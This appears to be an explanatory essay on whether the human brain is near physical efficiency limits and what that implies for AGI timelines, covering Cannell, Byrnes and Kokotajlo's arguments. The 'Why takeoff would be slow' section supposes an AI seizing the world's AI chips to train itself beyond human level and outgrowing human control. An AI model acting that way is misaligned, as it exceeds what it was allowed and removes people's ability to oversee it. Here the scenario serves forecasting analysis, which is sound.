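# The Human Brain as an Efficiency Benchmark for AI, and Which of Its Features AGI Needs

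## What it means to measure AI against the brain

People have long measured artificial intelligence (AI) against the human brain. For decades the brain was the only working example of general intelligence, and forecasters still use it when they ask what artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take, meaning a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that humans can. Some compare how much energy, space, time and experience a brain and a machine need for the same work. Others compare designs, and ask whether a machine has to share some of the brain's structure or ways of learning to match it.

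Current AI uses far more power and data than the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Poleg's running tally, *Frontier training power draw*, the largest AI training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts, enough for five million brains. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, compares the energy used in the final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that a child learns a language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models, the programs behind chatbots, typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

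Once a model has finished training, though, most of the gap closes. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy that went into developing it. A brain uses that much in under two minutes, which is less time than most people would need to read the message and write a decent reply. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use much more. Whether the brain is more efficient than AI therefore depends on the task.

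### Output divided by cost

Efficiency is output divided by the resources used to produce it, so comparing AI with the brain requires choosing a measure of each. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) shows how this choice affects the comparison for language. A modern AI chip draws hundreds of watts and the brain draws 20, so the brain uses far less power. But people speak about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses about 6 joules per word, and language models on current chips use less than that.

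The energy figures for both the brain and the machine can be challenged. The 20 watts a speaker's brain uses also keep the speaker breathing, upright and aware of the room. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, conclude that effortful, goal-directed thinking takes only 5 percent more energy than rest. If only that extra 5 percent is counted, a word takes about 0.3 joules, and the machines may no longer be more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 watts because a brain cannot switch off its other functions. The machine's figure per word leaves out training. A whole human body, at 100 watts, uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the biggest models may have more than a trillion.

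Energy is only one possible cost. Jacob Cannell's long 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* lists six measures for any physical system that learns:

- Energy, in operations per joule. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate the brain passes 3.5 to 35 trillion signals between nerve cells for each joule, and most of the 170 AI chips in one survey manage fewer than 3.5 trillion operations.
- Space, in operations per cubic millimetre. If two chips do the same work at the same rate and one is half the size, the smaller one is twice as efficient in space.
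- Speed, as the delay in doing a learned task. A person can tell what a photograph shows in somewhere between a tenth of a second and a second.
- Circuit size and depth, meaning how many parts a task needs and how many steps must follow one another. Each step in the brain takes about ten milliseconds, so recognising that photograph takes roughly ten to a hundred of them.
- Data, or how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers also call this sample efficiency. A child who knows a giraffe after two pictures beats a program that needs a hundred.
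- The quality of the learned skills themselves. Someone who has learned long multiplication will outdo an equally gifted person who can only add over and over.

Cannell leaves the last of these out of his analysis and judges the brain on tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. He grants that the case against the brain is quite strong for multiplying large numbers. Sandberg (2016) gives a similar example in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, where a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds and a person needs about an hour.

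Even a single item on that list, such as speed, can be measured in several ways. Neurons, the brain's nerve cells, fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock ticks. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) measures the rate of thought using the game Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one thing among about a million, so a player who wins routinely has processed 20 bits in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits per second or less. Yet the brain recognises a photograph quickly, because many slow neurons work on it at once.

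### Trading one cost for another

Costs also pull against each other. Running a language model means fetching its parameters from memory at every step, and the fetching takes the same energy whether the chip is serving one user or fifty. Operators therefore bundle requests into batches. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as

(mb + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of loading the parameters and m is the extra energy that each request adds. Say k is 100 units and m is 1. A batch of one then costs 101 units per token, a batch of ten costs 11, and a batch of a hundred costs 2. The catch is that bigger batches take longer to compute, so every user waits longer for the next word. Beyond a certain size the energy hardly falls any more and the wait goes on growing.

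Each way of running the model can be plotted by its energy use and its delay. Some settings are worse than another setting on both measures, so an operator has no reason to choose them. The remaining settings make up the Pareto frontier, where an operator can reduce energy use only by accepting more delay, and vice versa. Two operators can both be on the frontier with quite different settings, because one has customers who want fast responses and the other wants to cut electricity costs.

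Neurons face a similar trade-off between information per second and information per unit of energy. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that a neuron could carry the most information per second by firing about 250 times a second, but the average neuron fires around 4 times. That is much closer to the most energy-efficient rate, which is under 10 firings a second.

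A claim that the brain is near-optimal (within a factor of ten of the best achievable) therefore means little without a stated measure and constraints. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* states both, and concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a surface that sheds only so much heat, and a lifetime of about 10 billion moments of experience. None of those limits applies to a data centre with its own power station and a river for cooling.

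### The brain in numbers

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Each spike travels down the neuron's axon, a long fibre, to its synapses, the junctions where the axon releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is how the brain stores memories. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. It takes up most of the brain's volume but holds only about a fifth of its neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

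The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces that number to four male brains, a sample so small that the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found that used the same method covered five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion, a difference nobody has explained. For the cortex alone, the usual figure is 16 billion, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals in each study differed by a factor of two or more. An error of that size would be serious in an anatomy paper, but it matters little to forecasters, who mostly work in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

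Synapse counts are a bigger problem. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published figures from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. The low end for the whole brain is probably too low, since the counts that AI Impacts collects in *Neuron firing rates in humans* put 150 to 164 trillion in the neocortex alone.

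Firing rates are even less certain. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, settles on an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, Olin-Ammentorp uses 0.7, and the figure in Quanta is 4. Part of the uncertainty comes from how neurons were recorded. For decades, experimenters pushed an electrode through the cortex until it met a busy neuron, then recorded that one. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that this biased the data towards fast-firing cells. Perhaps 90 percent of neurons are nearly silent. The cortex's share of the brain's energy can support an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, which also favours the lower estimates.

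Estimates of the brain's power use are firmer. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and takes about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Most authors put its power use at 20 watts, *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25, and Cannell uses 10, so the estimates differ by a factor of about two. How the brain uses this energy depends on the tissue. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, about 70 percent goes to signalling, according to Jamadar and colleagues. In white matter, which is mostly long-distance axons, the share is 18 percent, and upkeep takes the rest.

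These uncertainties compound when combined. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and gets 18 to 640 trillion signals per second, a 35-fold range. That range does not include the uncertainty about how many computer operations one signal is worth, which also affects estimates such as Joseph Carlsmith's. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough for human-level work.

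### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about the brain and AI tend to run three claims together.

1. The brain is near a physical limit.
2. The brain's resources predict what AGI will need.
3. AGI requires some particular brain feature, meaning a structural or algorithmic property of brains such as a layered cortex or learning throughout life.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, even if the brain is at its limit, and no machine of its size could get more operations out of a joule, engineers might still write a very different program that does the same intellectual work with a thousandth of the operations and borrows nothing from the brain. The brain's energy use would then be a poor guide to AGI.

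Suppose the brain wastes most of its energy, AI programs happen to waste about as much, and AGI arrives at the brain's level of computing with a design no neuroscientist would recognise. Forecasters who extrapolated from the brain's resources would be right by luck. Or suppose the brain is wasteful and AGI ends up running on a hundredth of the brain's power, but no machine gets there until engineers work out how to let it keep learning after training. In that case, one feature of the brain would have been essential, but its wattage would have been uninformative.

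In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. This forecast is based on the brain's resources, and it depends on a guess about how much computing the brain does. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts implied about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. The forecast has held up poorly. In mid-2026, by Ostrovsky's figures, all the AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts, less than a hundredth of the power Krauss thought one such computer would need.

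Cannell thinks the brain is near a limit and expects AGI to become brain-like as a result, but he does not expect the first AGI to match the brain's energy use. In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that a lack of knowledge about algorithms is holding AGI back. He added that a machine using a kilowatt, a hundred times his figure for the brain, would still be worth running because human workers cost so much more than the energy they consume.

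How close the brain is to physical limits also depends on the measure. Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for its size. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put a neuron's computation a factor of 10⁸ away from the best possible bits per joule. The two figures differ in which outputs and which energy uses they count.

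### Why forecasters care

The answers bear on when AGI arrives, what it costs to run and how far it can improve afterwards. The last of these concerns takeoff, the growth of AI ability from human level to far beyond it, which counts as fast if it takes days to months. Cannell reasons that if the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of what physics allows in practice, hardware can improve about a millionfold after machines match people, and AI systems doing the research themselves might compress those decades of progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is already close to the limit, matching it uses up most of the room for improvement and takeoff is slower. Other forecasters prefer an outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out, without analysing its own workings. They might ask how often engineers have outdone a biological organ, and how much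 more energy the engineered version used. Analysing the brain itself has not produced agreement so far. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts the brain's power use at 12 watts and argues that a machine far beyond human ability is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computing would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts and thinks the world could power billions of human-level machines without dramatically raising its energy output.

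## The case that the brain is close to the best possible design

Jacob Cannell, a programmer with a background in graphics chips and neural networks, has made the most detailed case that evolution left engineers little room to improve on the brain. He published *Brain Efficiency* in January 2022 and defended it in the comments, where several AI safety researchers challenged nearly every step of his argument.

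### What the claim covers

Cannell compares the brain with conventional learning machines that share three of its limits. They run on 10 watts. They can shed only about a kilowatt of heat per square metre of surface, roughly the intensity of full sunlight, and Cannell takes this to imply a radius of about 10 centimetres. They learn from about 10 billion steps of experience, each a fifth of a second long, which is long enough for one glance or one word.

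The word "conventional" excludes some machines that physics allows. Brains and ordinary chips compute irreversibly, which means they destroy information as they go. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 will output 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output doesn't reveal which pair went in. Losing that information releases a minimum amount of heat set by physics. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it could release less than that minimum. Cannell grants that reversible or quantum computers might use far less energy than the brain, but he expects AGI to arrive on ordinary hardware before anyone builds a brain-sized one.

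Cannell puts the brain on or near a Pareto frontier in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), and he also never calls it optimal at everything. The paper replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden and lethal leap past human ability. It compares the brain to a car, which isn't badly designed just because it travels far below the speed of light.

### Why a slow brain might be the right one

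Signals travel about a million times more slowly in the brain than in a wire, and a neuron's top firing rate is lower than a computer's clock rate by a similar factor. The brain's low voltage explains only part of this slowness. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that electronic switches at the same voltage could still run a thousand times faster than neurons.

Cannell's explanation is that every operation uses energy. He thinks the brain already uses close to the minimum per operation, so power has to rise in proportion to speed. A brain-like machine that needs 10 watts at a thousand ticks per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

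If the power stays at 10 watts, a designer can choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. A machine that runs a million times faster can have only about a millionth of the memory. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for any machine that learns, because a fast machine with a tiny memory would keep forgetting things and spend its time relearning them.

Cannell supports this with a rough match between what a person sees and what a brain can hold. The image from a single glance compresses to about 100,000 bits, so 10 billion glances make 10¹⁵ bits. A brain with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at about 5 bits each, also stores 10¹⁵ bits. He doubts that this is a coincidence. He adds that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved very large brains along with lifespans of 40 years or more, as one would expect if a longer life gives an animal more to remember.

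The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Published synapse counts differ by a factor of ten, and people forget most of what they see, so it isn't obvious why a brain should have room to store all of it. The argument that energy limits speed doesn't depend on the match, though. It relies only on the fixed power budget and Cannell's view that the brain's operations already use little energy.

### Memory where the work happens

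A synapse stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the signals passing through, so the brain has no separate memory to fetch from. Engineers call hardware built this way neuromorphic. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, keeps a network's connection strengths in memory a few centimetres away and must fetch them each time it uses them.

Cannell calculates how much energy this would take for a network the size of a brain. Moving 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres takes 3,000 joules at his figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, and doing that a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so it needs about 10,000 times less energy to move its data. Physicists in the comments questioned the reasoning behind his figure for wires, though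 one got a similar number from the standard formula for charging a wire. The advantage of moving 10,000 times less data doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The same problem limits how fast an AI on GPUs could think. Cannell estimates that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. The network therefore has to be spread over about a thousand GPUs, which together can run about a thousand copies of it at once. A million GPUs could run a million copies, but each would still think at roughly human speed.

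Cannell also thinks textbook comparisons of algorithms mislead people here. They usually count steps and treat every memory access as equally fast, but in a real machine signals have to cross the device, and they have further to go in a bigger one. A processor that handles one instruction at a time leaves nearly all its circuitry idle while it waits. For a device 10 centimetres square made of the smallest possible parts, he estimates the potential advantage of doing everything in parallel at 16 orders of magnitude.

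### Size and heat

The brain does worst on size. Cannell estimates how much room its synapses and wiring would take up if each used the fewest molecules that would work, and concludes that the brain is at most 100 times wider than necessary and more likely about 10 times. He defends the brain's size on the grounds that a much smaller one would overheat. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have a hundredth of the surface area, so if it gave off the same power and could lose heat only by radiation, it would settle at about 900 °C.

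One reader objected that a smaller brain has shorter wires, which use less power. Cannell replied that the smaller brain would still overheat. Even if the wires used all of the brain's energy, its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 in his original calculation.

Other readers raised stronger objections. They pointed out that blood cools the brain and fans or water cool chips, so radiation hardly matters to either. One commenter calculated that water moving at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could carry off 400 megawatts of heat. Cannell answered that he had meant the temperature only as an illustration, and that the brain's heat is "not a serious cooling challenge". He also conceded that carrying heat to the skin might gain the brain a factor of ten.

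Cannell's figure for the brain's surface area also looks wrong. He spreads 10 watts over 0.01 square metres, but a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres has more than twelve times that surface, which lowers the heat from 1,000 watts per square metre to about 80. If heat was never a tight limit, it can't explain why the brain is ten times wider than it had to be. A better explanation may be the space that living cells need for upkeep, which Cannell leaves out of his minimum.

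### A hundred steps to recognise a photograph

The brain recognises a photograph in a second or less, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell infers in *Brain Efficiency* that the cortex learns circuits with close to the fewest steps possible. He therefore thinks that no superintelligence on ordinary hardware will think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed. An artificial brain on fast enough chips would still think much faster than a human, and Cannell expects AGI systems to do so.

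He extends the result from vision to other tasks on the grounds that the cortex is a general learner, which he had argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal ferrets. Some blind people use parts of their visual cortex to navigate by the echoes of clicks they make.

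A reader of the 2015 essay pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces, sometimes permanently. Cannell replied that damaging hardware also destroys the software on it, so a general learner would show the same pattern.

The ferret experiments support the idea that the cortex is a general learner, but they don't show that it learns everything equally well. A cortex that finds very short circuits for vision might still find inefficient ones for algebra.

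Cannell is more cautious about the number of parts in the brain's circuits than about the number of steps. He cites the retina, which filters and compresses images with only a few layers of cells, and the cerebellum, whose wiring resembles a layout that engineers consider ideal for multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. In that layout, input wires run one way, output wires run across them, and a device at each crossing holds one weight. He admits that it is difficult to make strong claims about circuits, but he thinks the current evidence best fits a highly efficient brain, and he knows of no significant evidence against this view.

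### Algorithms that slow neurons could never run

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied that neurons may be too slow for some good algorithms to have evolved. Suppose an algorithm could recognise an image with far fewer operations in total, but had to do a thousand of them one after another. At 10 milliseconds each, a brain would take ten seconds to run it. An animal that took ten seconds to recognise a leopard would be unlikely to survive, so the algorithm would not have evolved, even though it needs fewer operations.

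Cannell answered that counting operations leaves out the energy used to move data. A parallel algorithm may perform somewhat more operations and still use less energy, because each piece of data stays near the circuit that uses it. He compared two kinds of chip with tens of billions of transistors each. A processor built for sequential work has a few dozen cores and only a slightly higher clock speed than a GPU, which has tens of thousands of arithmetic units.

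Byrnes was still unconvinced because of the delay. He wrote that if his boss wanted the sine of a number within two clock cycles, he would have to store an enormous table of answers. With ten cycles he could use a much smaller table, and with 200 he could calculate the answer and store almost nothing. The brain might be wasting memory this way on some tasks. Byrnes also suggested that an AGI could pair a large parallel processor with a small fast one for the few jobs that benefit from it. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he compared this to a person with a pocket calculator, but told readers to "think much bigger than that".

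Yudkowsky had made a bolder version of the argument. He considered it obvious that a skilled builder could get general intelligence from fewer operations per second if a billion of them, rather than a hundred, could run one after another each second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replied that the systems leading towards AGI run on parallel chips. He added that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, are in one sense shallower than the brain, because signals pass through them once without looping back.

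This is true of a single token, but to write a long answer, a transformer has to run again for every token, and each run depends on the ones before it. A model that reasons through thousands of tokens is therefore doing a long serial computation with a shallow network. This shows that low depth alone hasn't been enough, though it isn't the alien algorithm that Byrnes had in mind, because people also reason one thought after another. Neither side has produced an algorithm that would settle the question, and Byrnes said he didn't know whether a good serial one exists.

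### From good hardware to good algorithms

Cannell argues that evolution probably did well on algorithms because he finds that it repeatedly got close to the limit on measures people can check, such as energy. He relies on this record because nobody can calculate the best possible algorithm for general intelligence the way physicists calculate the least energy needed to erase a bit.

In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, FeepingCreature objected that comparing brains with neural networks does not show whether both are wasteful by orders of magnitude. Byrnes agreed and wrote that if a brain and a network do a task about equally well, that is weak evidence that no third kind of algorithm could beat both.

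Cannell said it wasn't weak at all. He gave two reasons:

- Evolution had already come close to the limit on so many other measures that people should by now expect it to have done so here.
- Engineers search in a completely different way from evolution, and their search is arriving at similar algorithms and similar limits.

The second reason depends on how independent the two searches were. If they reached similar designs independently, those designs are probably good, but the agreement means much less if one search copied the other. AI researchers took the idea of adjustable connections between simple units from neuroscience, so their search was partly copied. Cannell anticipated this objection and replied that researchers had also tried many other approaches, which did worse. That shows that brain-like methods beat the alternatives people tried, but it is weak evidence about methods nobody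 has thought of.

Byrnes found a few cases where AI researchers may have independently discovered methods that the brain uses. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction of reward using the next one. Neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain after AI researchers had developed it, though Byrnes notes that such examples are controversial.

The exchange eventually became a dispute over the burden of proof. Another commenter imagined an algorithm that does everything the brain does with a millionth of the computing. Cannell answered that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has to show it. The commenter replied that Cannell's only real evidence was that neither evolution nor people had found one so far. By 2023 Cannell was openly relying on that evidence. He wrote that evolution had searched for hundreds of millions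 of years and reached similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom, and that human researchers had since repeated much of that search faster.

### Why takeoff would be slow

If the brain is near the limit, a machine that matches it has little room left for better hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* turns this into a bound on an AI's total intelligence, I:

I = min( I/flop × flop/J × J , I/flop × flop/$ × $ )

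A flop is one arithmetic operation, J is energy in joules and $ is money. The first term multiplies the software's intelligence per operation, the hardware's operations per joule, and the number of joules available. The second term uses dollars instead of joules, and the smaller of the two sets the limit. A takeoff lasting days would need at least one of these factors to grow by several orders of magnitude in that time. Cannell tries to rule out such growth for each factor.

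Cannell expects no sudden jump in operations per joule, because new chips take months or years to develop. An AI might instead seize existing chips. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which could together perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. If training a human-level system takes 10²⁶ operations, and each further level takes ten times as many as the last, an AI that controlled all of those chips couldn't quite get one level past humans in a week. If human level takes only 10²⁴, it might get two or three levels past.

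That estimate is out of date. A million chips of that generation drew less than a gigawatt, while by Ostrovsky's figures AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. An AI that seized all of it today would have far more computing power than the estimate assumed. Cannell expected hardware growth to change his numbers eventually. He also thought that a sudden takeoff would become harder with each year that passed without one, because people would have better AI of their own by then.

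He sees the most uncertainty in software. He reasons from video games, where programmers took only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware. No one, however clever, will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

Byrnes pictured takeoff differently. He thought the first AGI might be far less efficient than a brain, since people are willing to run a promising program on a roomful of GPUs. Its abilities could then grow quickly through better code, more or better training, or more chips. He excluded better chips because they would take too long to make. Cannell agreed that missing algorithms were what held AGI back, which makes his conclusion harder to defend. If one missing idea can hold AGI back when the hardware is already good enough, finding it could bring a large jump in ability, and no one can infer from the brain's energy efficiency how many more such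 ideas remain to be found.

*Brain Efficiency* can't fill that gap, because Cannell excluded learned skills and reasoning methods from it. Some readers thought people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan showed how much room there is for improvement, since they got extraordinary results from ordinary human brains. Cannell later answered that human ability levels off near the top. About 100 billion people have ever lived, he wrote, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as John von Neumann. But most of those people never learned to read, so a Bronze Age farmer's daughter with ten times von Neumann's talent would have left no evidence of it.

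Another reader objected that the same argument would have ruled out humans far surpassing chimpanzees, whose brains are presumably efficient too. Cannell accepts that this was a kind of takeoff. He attributes it to language, which let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it when they died, and he thinks such a change can happen only once. He may be right, but no one could have predicted language from the energy efficiency of ape brains.

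In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell published, objected more simply that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell had already conceded that energy probably wouldn't hold back early AGI, but he thought the world's power supply would limit how much AGI there could be. One commenter took this to mean that AI couldn't exceed the equivalent of about a billion human brains until the world generated more electricity.

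Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought people would have lost control long before then. He pointed out that SpaceX's staff use about as many calories as the same number of high school students, but only the staff can put a rocket into orbit. Cannell agreed that a small number of large minds with more experience than any human could have a strong advantage. So even if Cannell is right about hardware, AI could still outgrow human control, and his argument is mostly relevant to how quickly that might happen.

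### Why AGI would resemble a brain

Cannell also concludes that "the future of AGI is to become more like the brain, not less." He first argued in *Brain Efficiency* that if brains are extremely efficient, AGI will necessarily become brain-like, because the laws of physics require efficient intelligence to be brain-like.

A reader replied that the brain might be just one of several very different designs that are equally efficient. Cannell accepted this and said he should reword the passage. He still thought most efficient designs would be broadly similar to the brain, but agreed it was hard to show there was only one kind. Byrnes later raised the same point in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He too expects the first AGI to be broadly brain-like, but for different reasons, and he couldn't see how that conclusion followed from efficiency.

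Cannell also narrowed his claim as he explained it. He wrote that by "brain-like" he mostly meant neuromorphic, which made his statement almost a tautology. He expects the first AGI to run on GPUs. Once GPUs stop improving, he expects large gains only from chips that combine memory and processing, and after that only from reversible or quantum machines. Kokotajlo said that he wouldn't have objected if the essay had put it that way. Another commenter compared the word "neuromorphic" to calling aeroplanes "birdomorphic" because they have wings. Knowing that birds and aeroplanes both have wings is very little help in understanding an aeroplane.

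In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell gives a separate reason to expect AI to resemble the human mind. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models pick up human habits of thought, including a weakness for flattery and trouble multiplying large numbers. This argument would hold even if the brain wasted most of its energy.

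## The case that the brain's efficiency says little about what AI needs

A year before *Brain Efficiency* appeared, Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's efficiency, complexity and mysteriousness are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. He was answering people who expected transformative AI to be far off because nobody could reproduce what brains do. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which would include AGI and might include something narrower, such as a very powerful research tool.

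Kokotajlo presents the debate through two invented characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects AI soon, arguing that brains are giant neural networks, so engineers can match them by building giant neural networks. Once a brain-sized network can be trained for the length of a human lifetime, a milestone forecasters call the human-lifetime anchor, Shorty thinks the remaining details should take only a few years. Longs replies that brains differ from artificial networks in several ways. They probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts the connections that caused it. They also have chemical messengers and support cells with no obvious counterpart in software, and they can reassign tissue after an injury.

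The same two characters then argue about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty says that people will fly within a few years of building engines as strong for their weight as bird muscle. Longs replies that birds flap while the current designs use propellers, that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that no machine regrows its feathers. Longs was right about all of this, but people still built working aeroplanes.

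### Why an efficient brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced the same human brain even if transformative AI needed only a simple network ten times the brain's size, trained for ten times as long. If the brain would look the same whether AI is easy or hard to build, looking at it can't show which is true.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let S be the hypothesis that a simple, wasteful design would be enough, H the hypothesis that AI needs machinery as intricate as the brain's, and E the observation that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Then

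P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

In a made-up example, a forecaster starts out giving S a 40 percent chance and H a 60 percent chance. She thinks evolution would produce a brain like ours 95 percent of the time if S is true and 99 percent of the time if H is true. After she takes the brain's intricacy into account, her probability for S is (0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 0.38 / 0.974, or about 39 percent, which is only one point lower than where she started.

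Now suppose she thinks that under S, evolution would have settled for a simpler brain half the time. The 95 percent becomes 50, and her confidence in S drops to 25 percent. The argument therefore depends on how sure she is that evolution would build an intricate brain even when a crude one could do the job. Kokotajlo gives five reasons to be sure:

- Evolved things generally look complex and mysterious, even when simple designs work. People who watched buzzards glide without flapping guessed that the birds were drawing some kind of lift out of the air, and few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways.
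- A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even harder. Clever modules and instincts that save space are worth a lot.
- Experience is expensive too. An animal with a childhood ten times as long has many more chances to be eaten before it breeds, so it's better off being born with some of its behaviour.
- Evolution gets its optimisations almost free, since millions of animals live and die over millions of generations anyway.
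- A blank-slate brain might be very capable and still leave no descendants, because nothing would make it care about reproducing. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity is there to give it the right goals, and adds little to its ability.

Longs could reply that a long list of differences adds up. If ten independent features each shifted the odds as slightly as in the first calculation, the forecaster would end at 31 percent. But the features aren't independent. Once she has learned from a few of them that evolution builds intricately, she should expect the rest, so the tenth should barely change her forecast.

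When Kokotajlo brought up his own essay in the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell said that he generally agreed with it, and Kokotajlo later accepted that it didn't really contradict Cannell. Cannell even thought that the brain's efficiency was a reason to expect AGI sooner. If the brain is near a physical limit, its 10 watts can't support much more computing than a modern GPU performs, so AGI may not need much more either. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't undermine this inference, which uses efficiency only to put an upper limit on the brain's computing and doesn't assume that a machine must be efficient too.

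### Brute force and the first engines

More computing power can make up for missing ideas in two ways. Engineers can use it to search for better designs, as evolution did. They can also use it to build bigger networks and train them for longer, so that cruder designs start to work and there is less to discover. Kokotajlo puts more weight on the second way. He doesn't claim that every failed design would work at a larger scale. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger, but engines that strong would have made it much easier to find a different design that flew.

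Kokotajlo's own example of such a design was flawed. He imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and most of its weight slung low to keep it steady. A reader pointed out, and he admitted, that low weight doesn't steady a craft whose rotors tilt with it. Extra power would have lifted the craft, but somebody would still have had to work out how to balance it.

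Before collecting engine data, Kokotajlo guessed that the power an engine gives per kilogram had determined when people first flew. Partway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its power per kilogram was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines of the period. The ratio rose over the years, and powered flight arrived around the time it reached the level of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had heard from a friend that the Wrights won because they studied birds and tested their ideas quickly. He concluded that such things determined who flew first but not the decade, which depended on engines.

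He acknowledges gaps in the data. He couldn't find power or weight figures for many engines. He lists most of the steam engines at the weight of a whole locomotive, perhaps half of which wasn't engine. His figure for birds comes from one species. Human muscle gives only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so the first aircraft engines may also have been the first to give much more power per kilogram than a person pedalling. That could explain the date without reference to birds.

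A bigger weakness is that Kokotajlo knew when flight began before he tested his idea. A forecast made in 1890 that named the ratio and got the decade right would be far better evidence. A good engine also wasn't enough, since Samuel Langley's rival aeroplane had much more power for its weight than the Wrights' did and still fell into the Potomac twice in 1903. This fits Kokotajlo's view that engines determined the decade of the first flight and not who made it, but almost any failure in those years would fit it too. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent weak evidence.

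### What an argument from a brain feature has to show

Kokotajlo objects to arguments of one form. The brain has some property that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give it to an AI, and evolution took a very long time to produce it, so transformative AI must be far away. Plenty of properties would fit that description even if transformative AI was a year away. For such an argument to count, Kokotajlo says, it has to establish two things:

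1. Transformative AI probably needs the property.
2. Engineers won't find it fairly soon after they have enough size and training time.

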